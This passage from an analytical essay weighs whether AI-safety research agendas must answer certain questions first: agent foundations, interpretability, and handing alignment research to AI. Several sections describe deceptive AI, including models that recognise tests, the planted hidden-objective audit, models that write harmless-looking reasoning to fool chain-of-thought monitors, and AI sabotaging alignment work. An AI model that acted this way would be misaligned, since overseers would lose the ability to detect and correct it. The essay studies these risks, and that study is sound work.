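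McCarthy and Hayes themselves asked for commitments, which are easier to supply than answers. They joked that AI would be in a hopeless state if it had to wait for philosophers to agree, and thought that just trying to write the program would rule out most philosophical positions. On this reading, the reply is fairly convincing. But if training produces the assumption about the phone, the system's designers don't need to have formulated it, and the question doesn't have to be on their research agenda.

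The reply can also make the requirement too easy to meet. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy attributed beliefs to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold. If having such beliefs counts as settling part of the theory of knowledge, then every machine that reacts to its surroundings meets the requirement, and the requirement no longer helps researchers decide what to study.

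The original claim holds up well for designers who write the representation by hand, since they can't avoid deciding what to put in it. It looked like a claim about all of AI because in 1969 no other method seemed likely to produce general intelligence. The ideas in the paper were still useful, and people who build planning programs kept working on the problems it raised.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

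Other examples, such as the atomic bomb, would support the claim that theory has to come first. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons produces barium, a sign that its nuclei were splitting. Within months, physicists had shown that each split releases more than one neutron on average, so a chain reaction might be possible. Without these findings, nobody would have had a reason to spend years separating the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, and it is hard to imagine anybody assembling tens of kilograms of it by accident. A chain reaction started naturally about two billion years ago in a uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon, but it ran as a slow reactor and didn't explode.

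Steam engines also suited trial and error better than atomic bombs did, which helps to explain the results. Newcomen could build an engine, watch it fail and change a valve, and even a bad engine pumped some water. The bomb's designers couldn't rely on trial and error, because partial success was worth almost nothing and each attempt used up material that had taken years to produce. Anyone who cites steam engines to show that a new field can manage without a theory should ask whether that field can tolerate bad versions.

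Three or four famous cases are too few to show how often fields need an answer before they can reach their goal. They are also famous partly because people like stories about practical people who got there before the scientists. A fairer test would collect old research agendas that called some question indispensable, chosen without regard to what happened next, and check whether each field reached its goal and whether anybody had answered the question by then. McCarthy and Hayes's paper would qualify, but the thermodynamics example wouldn't, since nobody in 1700 seems to have said that engine builders must wait for a theory of heat. The collection would also have to include fields that never reached their goal, because a missing answer may be what stopped them.

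## Three disputed necessity claims in AI safety

Like McCarthy and Hayes, people who work on AI safety have often declared in advance that a question must be answered. Three of their claims have drawn detailed replies: that we must understand agency before building powerful AI, that we must be able to read an AI's inner workings before it becomes very capable, and that we must work out how to align superintelligence before handing the research to AI. Nobody can check these claims against the outcome yet, but we can ask exactly what we are supposed to need and whether anyone has found a serious alternative.

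### Understanding agency and abstraction before building powerful AI

The oldest claim comes from MIRI. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted a theory of agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. They asked, for example, how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and how it can reason reliably about a more intelligent agent. They granted that engineers have often built things before anyone had the theory. But where mistakes can put lives at risk, they wrote, "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first".

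They qualified this claim considerably. They said people need not solve every part of the problem in advance, and they often promised only that their research would make aligned systems easier to develop. They also thought people might build generally intelligent systems without the theory, which was what worried them, so impressive AI built without it doesn't refute them. Their claim is about aligned AI, and especially about what justifies trusting it. They wrote that it isn't enough for a system to seem aligned, and that people also need a formal understanding of why their confidence is justified. Like the physicists' calculation in 1945, such an understanding could be necessary to justify an action that would have turned out well anyway.

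To show why testing isn't enough, Soares and Fallenstein described an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system could find stranger shortcuts, perhaps only after people had started relying on it.

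This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that only a theory of agency could make up for their limits. Soares and Fallenstein tried to show that stronger claim with an analogy from chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle choose a move by searching the tree of possible continuations. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program before people understood this idea.

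Chess programs have since complicated the analogy. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network that plays fast online games at grandmaster level without exploring a tree of moves. They trained it on the judgements of Stockfish, a program that does explore one, so the network's training still depended on Shannon's idea. But nobody needs that idea to trust the network's play. People can test it over thousands of games, because losing at chess does no harm. The analogy therefore supports MIRI only where finding out by trying is too dangerous.

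Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's case in 2017, after he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write it down. As he understood it, MIRI's leaders thought a catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on many of these problems. They knew of no other approach but allowed that somebody might find one, so their claim was that this progress was nearly, but not strictly, necessary.

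The version of the argument Dewey found most convincing starts from the premise that people may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they will probably fail. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise about minor mistakes, since most machines work despite many small design flaws.

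Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be disastrous. But he couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete theory of that kind to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to provide much of the same help. In particular, he had hopes for training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of.

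Dewey's percentages don't directly contradict MIRI's claim. MIRI's leaders were estimating the chance of success without the theory, whereas most of Dewey's reservations were about whether the theory would help. Both could be right, in which case people would probably fail with or without the theory. Dewey did disagree with them about the alternative, which was to train AI to reason as people do. If that can make AI safe, MIRI's theory isn't necessary, even if it would have worked.

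Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for this research. Rice considered the view that HRAD is the overwhelming priority and that people are in serious trouble if they neglect it. He found several possible arguments for this view and combined them into one formula:

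A and (B or (C and D) or E)

The letters stand for these claims:

- A: safety research on machine learning systems isn't promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AGI.
- C: people can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: a precise theory would help to align AGI.
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

Only A is about alternatives, and the whole formula is false if A is false. Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising than HRAD, so he could reject the formula whatever he thought of the rest. But even if all five claims are true, so that one family of alternatives is unpromising and a theory would help, it doesn't follow that HRAD is necessary. An approach outside that family might still work, and so might an unpromising one. Rice and Manheim (2022) call HRAD one of the most controversial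 and ambitious approaches to AI safety in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a later paper on the same debate.

One commenter objected that Rice had treated HRAD as the only prerequisite for aligned AGI. The commenter suggested asking how little research, beyond what the AI field will finish anyway, would make aligned AGI possible. HRAD could be an excellent choice if it is likely to be part of that additional research. This is a sensible way to choose a project, but more than one small set of results might be enough, and HRAD need not belong to all of them.

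In 2022 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that most alignment plans don't address the hard parts of the problem. He expected an AI's abilities to suddenly begin carrying over to many new areas while its good behaviour did not, and he called this the "sharp left turn". He went through about a dozen plans and asked whether each would keep an AI directed at a chosen goal through that change. For example, he was unimpressed by the idea of training an AI to be truthful, because he thought nobody could yet keep such an AI directed even at a much simpler goal, such as making as much diamond as possible.

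If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, every plan that involves building such an AI must still work when the turn happens. That makes the problem unavoidable, but it doesn't show that solving it requires any particular theory. Soares allowed for solutions that don't start from a theory of agency. He thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might succeed so completely that people could understand and direct one of the first AGIs. He considered this very unlikely, though slightly more plausible than the most hopeful version of Wentworth's plan.

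Paul Christiano replied that he would agree if people had looked at many plausible approaches, become convinced that they fail, and then introduced the sharp left turn to explain what the failures have in common. He didn't yet see such a pattern. Wentworth had begun by criticizing Christiano's way of working, but he wrote that he basically accepted this reply. Christiano was asking for much the same search that Wentworth had recommended to Berg. Richard Ngo, another of the researchers Soares discussed, assigned about 20% probability to Soares's view.

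In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth asked which features of an environment many different minds would all come to use as concepts, and how to find those concepts inside a trained system. He called the study of these questions "understanding abstraction" and used three very different plans to argue that it is a robust bottleneck.

| Plan | Why it needs an understanding of abstraction |
|---|---|
| Find a good goal among an AI's internal concepts and direct the AI at it | Researchers have to know which structures inside the AI are concepts, and what they refer to |
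| Develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on | The theory has to say, for example, when one thing counts as a copy of another |
| Improve philosophy enough to work out what people really want | Much of philosophy consists of making ordinary concepts precise |

The first row is the most persuasive. Researchers often assume that a single artificial neuron, or another easily measured structure, stands for a single concept, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because they have chosen the units themselves instead of discovering which ones the network uses. He may well be right, but the plan might still work with units that are only roughly correct. Wentworth says approximations are fine as long as they don't break down completely in some situations.

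He doesn't claim strict necessity either. In *The Plan*, he gives roughly a 10% chance that developers could align AI just by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear, a path on which nobody first works out a theory of abstraction. He also says that if AGI were only about 18 to 24 months away, he would change strategy and put something together from the best understanding available. Even then, he expects partial understanding to help.

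Researchers also disagree about how much progress Wentworth has made. Soares shared Wentworth's hope for a theory of abstraction, but complained that a central theorem applied only to systems with infinitely many variables, whereas the world contains finitely many windows, trees and other things people have concepts of. Wentworth reported in *The Plan* that his newer framework no longer needs infinite systems. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to join the work, but it doesn't establish whether the work is necessary.

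MIRI changed course in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still thought understanding was necessary, but favored a halt because they concluded that people were unlikely to gain it soon enough.

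As of late 2026, nobody has produced the theory that Soares and Fallenstein wanted. Companies have built very capable systems without it, so powerful AI doesn't need such a theory to work, but MIRI never claimed that it did. These systems don't show whether people can safely build one that they could no longer correct. MIRI's argument supports the view that the theory is nearly necessary for that goal if small design mistakes really are fatal and nobody can repair them later. Without that premise, it shows only that the theory is relevant. Wentworth's argument gives a good reason to work on abstraction, but a 10% chance of success without that work is too high to call it nearly necessary, unless the chance with it is far higher.

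### Reading the inner workings of AI before it becomes very capable

Wentworth's first plan relies on interpretability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for its urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Nobody decides what most of the numbers in a trained network will do, so a company can know how it trained a model without knowing how the model arrives at an answer. Amodei thought AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

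Amodei's claim is weaker than the common reading of it, which is that developers must be able to read a model's workings before it becomes very capable. He calls total ignorance of how models work "unacceptable", and a modest amount of interpretability would end total ignorance, since nobody was totally ignorant even in 2025. The word "unacceptable" also makes this a claim about what people may responsibly do, not about what will happen if they do it. Amodei set a more demanding target for Anthropic, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

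His argument is strongest for AI that might deceive people. A model that behaves well in every test may have good aims, or it may have recognized the tests. If it recognizes every test of that kind, running more of them won't show which is true. Examining its internal workings might, because whatever would make it behave differently outside tests must be somewhere inside it.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). They secretly trained a model to seek the approval of the automated systems that grade AI answers, including by exploiting those systems' errors. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

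This is evidence that looking inside a model can help, but not that it is necessary, because the successful teams combined interpretability with other methods, such as searching the training data and prompting the model to behave in revealing ways. A team that found the hidden aim in the training data didn't also have to find it in the network. The researchers had also planted the problem, so they knew there was something to find. A company checking its own model would not know whether there was, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

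Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor studying a model's behaviour is likely to detect deception with high reliability. Current tools describe only part of what a network does, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they looked in the right place. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards.

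Nanda's team had recently tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool meant to separate a network's activity into individual concepts. When the team used them to spot harmful requests unlike those in the training examples, they did worse than a much simpler classifier that also worked from the network's activity. In late 2025, Nanda and his colleagues explained that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to developing methods that help with particular problems. This shift makes complete understanding look further off, though one team's experience can't show that it is out of reach.

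Nanda doubts that people will achieve reliable interpretability in time. If he is right, anyone who says it is strictly necessary for safety must conclude that people have no safe way to build very capable AI and should wait. People who go ahead with several imperfect safeguards instead are betting that it isn't strictly necessary.

One of those safeguards is to read what a model writes while it works on a problem. Many recent models reason step by step in ordinary language before answering, and a person or another AI can check this text for signs of a harmful plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity. Models might learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, or developers might build models that reason in numbers nobody can read. The text may also leave out what produced the answer.

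OpenAI gave some support to this worry in 2026, when it reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. That makes interpretability more important, because people have more reason to look inside a model when they can learn less from what it writes. But it doesn't make interpretability necessary or any more likely to work.

An invented example shows how the one safeguard affects the need for the other. Suppose a developer's tests miss 30% of harmful plans, and interpretability misses 50%. Reading the model's reasoning misses 20% when the text is easy to monitor and 60% when it isn't. If the methods fail independently, the developer will miss the following shares of harmful plans:

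| Methods in use | Reasoning easy to monitor | Reasoning hard to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and written reasoning | 6% | 18% |
| Tests, written reasoning and interpretability | 3% | 9% |

Interpretability halves the share in both columns, so it is relevant whatever the developer's standard. Whether she needs it depends on how many misses she can accept. If her limit is 10%, she needs it only when the reasoning is hard to monitor. At 5%, she needs it even when the reasoning is easy to monitor. When the reasoning is hard to monitor, neither combination meets the 5% limit, so she has to find another safeguard or not use the model. A model that deliberately hides its plans would probably fool several methods at once, which would make all these figures too optimistic.

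There are also alternatives that don't require detecting bad plans. A developer can limit what a model has access to, or use it only for tasks in which it could do little damage. These measures make the model less useful, and they become less reliable as it grows more capable. Developers also don't necessarily have to understand a capable model before building it, because they can study it before releasing it. That is reasonable if the model can do little harm while they study it, but if it might do serious harm during training, studying the finished model comes too late.

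Successful interpretability would not always be enough either. Soares thought it could solve the hardest problems only if the tools kept working on a far more capable AI, the AI's design allowed people to direct it at a chosen concept, and people understood the AI well enough to do so. Someone who detects a dangerous aim in a model still has to remove it, and training the model until the sign of the aim disappears may only teach it to represent the aim in another way.

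By late 2026, developers had released models far more capable than those Amodei wrote about, and nobody could fully interpret them. If those models count as very capable, the deadline has already been missed, and people who claim it had to be met need to explain what has gone wrong as a result. If "very capable" means a system that could defeat any attempt to correct it, the deadline may still be in the future. People who make the claim should say which level of capability they mean, or they can keep moving the deadline as models improve.

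On present evidence, interpretability is clearly relevant, and it may be necessary for high confidence that a very capable model isn't deceiving people, because the other methods depend on evidence the model can control. Amodei's argument doesn't establish that interpretability is strictly necessary, or even nearly necessary, for a model to actually be safe, because a model can have harmless aims that nobody can read.

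### Working out how to align superintelligence before handing the research to AI

Perhaps AI could resolve both difficulties by developing the theory of agency and the tools for reading networks. Soares and Fallenstein already expected to delegate some of the work. They thought a capable automated engineer could make sound contributions to computer vision, for example, even if its own vision was poor at first. But they thought it would be unsafe to delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent system with reasons to deceive people, least of all the problem of making such systems safe. They therefore wanted people to concentrate on what a first reliable system would require.

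In *The Plan*, Wentworth used a comedy sketch to make a similar point. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't help her much, however good he is at drawing, because she doesn't understand what she is asking for. Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment will be in the same position. He wrote that their ability to delegate the work is "mostly bottlenecked on our own understanding of alignment".

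At that stage he was comparing uses of effort, arguing that a small improvement in the client's understanding does more good than one anywhere else. In the 2025 exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, he made a claim of necessity, writing that people can't safely hand over all technical and strategic work to AI until they have solved the full problem of aligning superintelligence.

Wentworth gave two reasons. People need to be able to tell good research from what he calls slop, work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. They also need to make sure the AI they trust will build trustworthy successors, and that those successors will do the same. He argued that these two problems are the core of aligning superintelligence, and that anyone who has dealt with them has finished the hard part, so handing over the research can't be a way to avoid it.

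Wentworth was now in the position Berg had occupied in 2022, and by his own standard he had to show that there was no other way.

Greenblatt suggested that people could judge the AI instead of each piece of its research. By examining it on other matters, they might find that its judgement, taste and habits of thought are good enough. The AI might also reduce the danger in ways other than alignment research. Similarly, a patient who can't assess an operation can still choose a surgeon by finding out how his earlier patients fared and whether he admits his mistakes.

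To test Wentworth's view, Greenblatt asked him to imagine handing the work to aliens, or to some other group of people. Wentworth answered that with people it would depend on the details, but that aliens would kill us through slop. He thereby concedes that people can sometimes hand over work they don't fully understand. The remaining dispute is whether the AI systems would be more like trustworthy people or more like aliens, and whether anyone could tell. Patients can learn from a surgeon's record because a surgeon's failures are usually visible. If an AI's worst mistakes appear only after people depend on it, a good record is weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

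What the AI must be like is also a separate question from what people must know. Even if Wentworth is right that a handover goes well only if the AI produces sound research and builds trustworthy successors, it doesn't follow that people must have worked out how to guarantee that it will, any more than the patient has to know how medical schools produce good surgeons. People need some reason to think the AI will do these things before they can responsibly rely on it, but that reason needn't be a complete theory of superintelligence.

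The need for trustworthy successors makes this harder. Suppose each generation of AI has a 98% chance of passing on its good aims to the next. The chance that the aims survive 20 generations is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 99.9% at each step, it is about 98%. So a method good enough for one handover may not be good enough for a long series. But this calculation uses the same chance at every step, as if no generation were better at the task than the last. If later systems are better alignment researchers than earlier ones, the risk at each step should fall, which is the main hope behind the handover.

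Greenblatt estimated that careful, laborious use of current methods, with many experiments, could reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and said he could imagine being persuaded it was considerably lower. If that is right, success without a new paradigm is likely, so a new paradigm isn't even nearly necessary. But someone who insists on at least a 90% chance of success could accept his estimate and still think people need to understand more first.

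Wentworth found it hard to imagine that today's techniques would work on a far superhuman AI, which might not be a neural network. Greenblatt replied that people could deliberately build it with machine learning so that the techniques still applied, even if another design would be more competitive. Wentworth thought that very unlikely, and wasn't sure it would work even in principle, but he accepted that people could try to push today's methods that far and turn down every chance to switch. Under the first test Wentworth had given Berg, any possible way to avoid the supposed necessity counts against the claim. Greenblatt's route is enough to put the claim in doubt by that test, but it is much less clear that the route offers a realistic hope.

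Both men were also vague about the goal. Carlsmith tried to fix this in a 2025 essay on what it would mean to solve the alignment problem. On his definition, people have solved it if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get the main benefits of the agents' abilities, and have avoided losing control to AI. He counts a system as superintelligent if it is vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task, even if a much more powerful one is possible. He rejects several more demanding goals as part of the definition:

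- being able to build the most powerful AI possible, safely
- keeping up with rivals who take no precautions at all
- making sure that nobody ever loses control of AI in future
- giving AI exactly the values that people would hold after ideal reflection

These distinctions weaken Wentworth's claim. If people can safely get help from the first superintelligent systems, they don't have to plan now for much more powerful ones, because they can ask the first systems how to proceed or whether to stop. Carlsmith points out that if those systems try their hardest and can't find a safe way forward, "it's not as though we humans would've done better". He also notes that people might get many of the benefits without superintelligent agents, for example from AI that doesn't act on its own or is only somewhat better than people.

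But Carlsmith still leaves a problem to solve. People have to be able to trust the first systems they ask for help, and those systems have to want to keep their successors safe. He says openly that his definition assumes this. People could also solve the problem in his sense and lose control soon afterwards, perhaps because a more reckless company has already released something dangerous.

Carlsmith took up the first systems in another essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). People can check some research results by experiment, such as whether a training method makes a model more honest on problems with known answers. Other research is more like philosophy, where people struggle to agree on whether an argument is good, even when a human wrote it. Carlsmith suggested starting with the work that is easier to check and using it to make AI trustworthy enough to help with the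 rest. He didn't assume this would succeed, since the AI might hold back or sabotage its work, people might misjudge it, or they might run out of time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that this would raise many problems besides alignment. Some of these can wait until superintelligent AI is available to help, but not those that will arrive sooner or those in which early decisions will be hard to reverse.

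We can apply the same test to Wentworth's claim. People must work out how to trust the first AI themselves, because they won't yet have a trusted AI to do it for them. They could postpone aligning its distant successors, as long as nobody builds those successors in the meantime. If companies are racing, there may be only months between the first AI that can do useful research and a system that nobody can control. People would then need to have worked out more of the answer themselves beforehand, or to have agreed in advance to slow down.

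People have begun to test part of this dispute. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers. Such studies can show whether AI makes progress on alignment problems whose results people know how to score. If it does, the claim that people must work out everything themselves is false. But Wentworth is mainly worried about wrong results that look good to everyone. To test for those, researchers would need problems on which they know the right answer and the AI's human judges don't.

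As of late 2026, nobody has safely handed all alignment research to AI or shown that it can't be done. Wentworth's argument doesn't support the claim that a complete human solution is strictly necessary, because he infers what people must know from what a trustworthy AI must be like. The argument could support near-necessity if research done by AI is full of errors that people can't detect and later systems won't correct, but he and Greenblatt disagree about whether it is. It gives much stronger support to a smaller requirement, which is that before people hand a system decisions they can't take back, they need some reason to trust it that doesn't come from the system alone.

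## Whether an agenda needs to claim necessity

None of these three arguments establishes strict necessity, but the research could still be worth doing. A project is worth doing if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses and the value of whatever the researchers would otherwise have done, and a question can easily meet that standard without being necessary.

### What an answer is worth

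Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), showed how to put a number on what an answer is worth. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning the answer rather than before. Let U(a, s) be how good the result is if somebody takes action a in state s, and let E be the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

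Value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

She picks the best action for each state in the first term, but has to pick one action for all states in the second. The value is zero if the same action is best in every state. For example, a traveller with a universal adapter should pay nothing to learn the shape of the sockets.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Suppose the work is equally likely to cost the company any amount up to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be any amount up to $2 million. The company's best bid is then $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only about $10,000 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it. The company can expect a profit without knowing either fact, but learning the rival bid is worth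 27 times as much as learning the cost.

The value of working on a question depends partly on how much the work raises the chance of an answer. The work may not produce one, and somebody else may answer the question anyway.

Suppose doctors want to treat a brain disease. Every possible treatment requires getting a drug into the brain, and nobody yet knows how, so answering the delivery question is strictly necessary. The disease has a 60% chance of coming from an infection and a 40% chance of coming from a genetic fault, and the field can afford to develop only one drug. Once the doctors can deliver it, a drug aimed at the right cause has a 50% chance of working, and one aimed at the wrong cause has a 20% chance. If they don't know the cause, they should aim at the infection, which gives them a 38% chance of success. Learning the cause would raise that to 50%, so it is useful, but it isn't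 necessary because they could succeed without it.

A new team has a year to spend. It has a 50% chance of finding the cause, and nobody else is looking for it. The table shows how many percentage points the team could add to the chance of a treatment by working on each question.

| State of the delivery question | Chance of an answer without the team | Chance with the team | Gain from working on delivery | Gain from working on the cause |
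|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others will probably answer it | 90% | 92% | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Hard to advance | 50% | 51% | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Neglected, and the team can help | 5% | 15% | 3.8 | 0.3 |

In the first two cases, the team should study the cause, even though no treatment is possible without an answer to the delivery question. In the third, it should work on delivery, because knowing the cause is worth little when the doctors will probably have no way to get a drug to it.

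### How published agendas justify their questions

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, justified his questions by what people would do with the answers. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), he asked how hard it will be to align AI. If there were good arguments that it will be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading that message and pushing for coordination. They could instead help the countries or laboratories most likely to make wise decisions move faster if there were good arguments that alignment won't be very hard.

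This is close to the definition of the value of information. It also lets Karnofsky ask for less than Berg did, since he wants "well-argued, best-guess answers" and Berg originally asked for correct ones. One of his questions is how funders who care about the long-term future should invest their money. An extra percentage point of return each year on $10 billion adds at least $1 billion over ten years, which makes the question worth studying, though people could presumably make AI safe even if the funders' returns were mediocre. Karnofsky says a lack of good research on such questions is holding up progress, but he still thinks it is valuable to build up money and influence in the meantime.

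Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson made a similar case for strategy research, which asks how best to achieve a high-level goal such as reducing existential risk. They thought it worth doing only if it significantly improves people's understanding of which actions help and which do harm, and if researchers can get the information with reasonable effort. In their model, progress is slow while researchers are still making sense of the subject, then speeds up, then slows again once they have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The best use of an extra researcher therefore changes as a field matures.

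Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave each of ten existing research areas a score out of 10 for how much it helps to prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He separately rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030.

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
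| Theory of agency | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected companies to work on robustness anyway, because they can't sell AI products that fail whenever conditions change. Similarly, others will probably answer the delivery question in the first row of the earlier table. Critch gave the theory of agency only 3 for helpfulness, whereas MIRI's leaders thought progress on much the same subject was nearly necessary. Both could be right, because Critch was rating contributions to an area. He thought arbitrary contributions to the theory of agency might not help and some could be misused, but work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful.

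Critch called his scores entirely subjective and didn't claim that any of the ten areas was indispensable. But he argued that research on aligning a single AI with a single person is inadequate, because many people and many AI systems will interact. This implies that other research is needed too, but doesn't establish which area will supply it.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 specialists' ratings of 105 areas of AI reliability and security. For each area they knew, the specialists rated two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get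 each area's "promise" score.

A specialist can agree with both statements about dozens of areas without thinking any of them is necessary. The top-ranked area, which studies how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Multiplying the ratings also pushes hard problems down the list. An area scores 5 if everyone rates it 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, but 9 if everyone is neutral on both. O'Brien and colleagues partly corrected for this by separately listing eight areas that respondents rated highly important but not tractable at that scale.

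*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and more than 100 other contributors, uses stronger wording, stating several times that dealing with a danger "requires" particular research. For example, it says that managing the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, requires special safety tools. But it argues mainly from recent events, such as a sharp rise in misuse and the estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. This evidence makes the work urgent, but it doesn't show that no other approach would work.

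They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that users can remove too easily. Better safeguards would take more research, but better incentives to use existing methods might have prevented many of the incidents.

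So of these agendas, only Berg's depends on an explicit argument for necessity, but in the comments under *Paradigm-building* he said he didn't really think necessity was the core claim of his sequence. He would have preferred the core claim to be that the framework helps the field get from where it is to where it wants to be. The reader who sided with him likewise called the questions useful starting points for many kinds of research. This defence holds up against most of Wentworth's criticism, but not against his charge that some of the questions could mislead researchers.

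### Going where effort changes most

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center took the argument for usefulness further and questioned whether researchers should look for bottlenecks at all. In *Mark Xu's Shortform*, he urged many alignment researchers to switch to AI control, which means keeping people safe and getting useful work out of AI even if the AI isn't aligned. He thought people should keep switching until an extra unit of research in either field would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the same amount. He guessed this would lead to a roughly even split among his readers.

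Wentworth objected that Xu was asking whether work would add some marginal value, when he should have asked whether it would address a bottleneck. He accused Xu of the epsilon fallacy, which is to count on many small gains adding up to a large one. A commenter on *The Epsilon Fallacy* gave the example that if natural gas produces half as much carbon as coal, even a complete switch from coal to gas can at most halve emissions.

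Xu replied that the best way to make a sum small is to work where effort reduces it fastest, which may not be on the largest number. Suppose one danger contributes 30 percentage points to the total risk and another contributes 5. If a year's work would cut the first by 0.1 points and the second by 1 point, it is better to start with the second. Xu thought people could commit the fallacy in either direction, by valuing every small improvement or by taking a chance on any problem that is large enough.

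He also doubted that anyone could reliably predict where the bottlenecks in such an uncertain project would be. He thought people have historically found them by trying things, seldom just by thinking. On this view, a successful project removes one possible bottleneck, and a failed one is evidence of where a bottleneck might be. Wentworth's transistor example gives this view some support, since Wentworth identified its robust bottlenecks in hindsight.

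Xu agreed that it is better to work on bottlenecks than on other things, and said that people who think they have found one should try to resolve it. He favored control partly because so few people had worked on it that he thought more work would show where the bottlenecks are. Wentworth accepted that not knowing where the bottlenecks are is a reasonable objection in general, but thought that people know enough in AI safety. They still disagreed about how to tell when people know enough.

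### What a necessity claim adds

Wentworth wanted the questions behind a paradigm to be necessary so that one framework could serve people who work in different ways. The brain disease example shows why a merely useful question may not do this. Learning the cause adds 12 percentage points for a field that can develop only one drug and is unsure which to choose, but it adds nothing for someone already certain that the cause is an infection, or for a field that can develop both drugs. All of them need an answer to the delivery question, so people who disagree about the probabilities could still agree to work on it.

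An agenda can also appeal to mutual interest to encourage cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the research often benefits every country and company, with little loss of competitive advantage. Rivals can accept this without agreeing that any of the research is indispensable. But it gives them less reason than a claim of necessity would to continue if the research becomes expensive or starts to help a competitor.

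A stronger reason to care about necessity is that required conditions multiply. If success needs all of n conditions, then:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that people meet that condition, given that they meet the ones before it. If four conditions are at 90% and a fifth is at 5%, the chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3.3%. Adding ten points to one of the 90% conditions raises this to only about 3.6%, while adding ten points to the 5% condition raises it to about 9.8%. If the fifth condition were impossible to meet, improving the other four would leave the chance of success at zero.

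The improvement to the weak condition adds 18 times as much to the chance of success as the other improvement does. Somebody who judges each project by how much it would help if everything else went well would miss this, because on that assumption both improvements add ten points.

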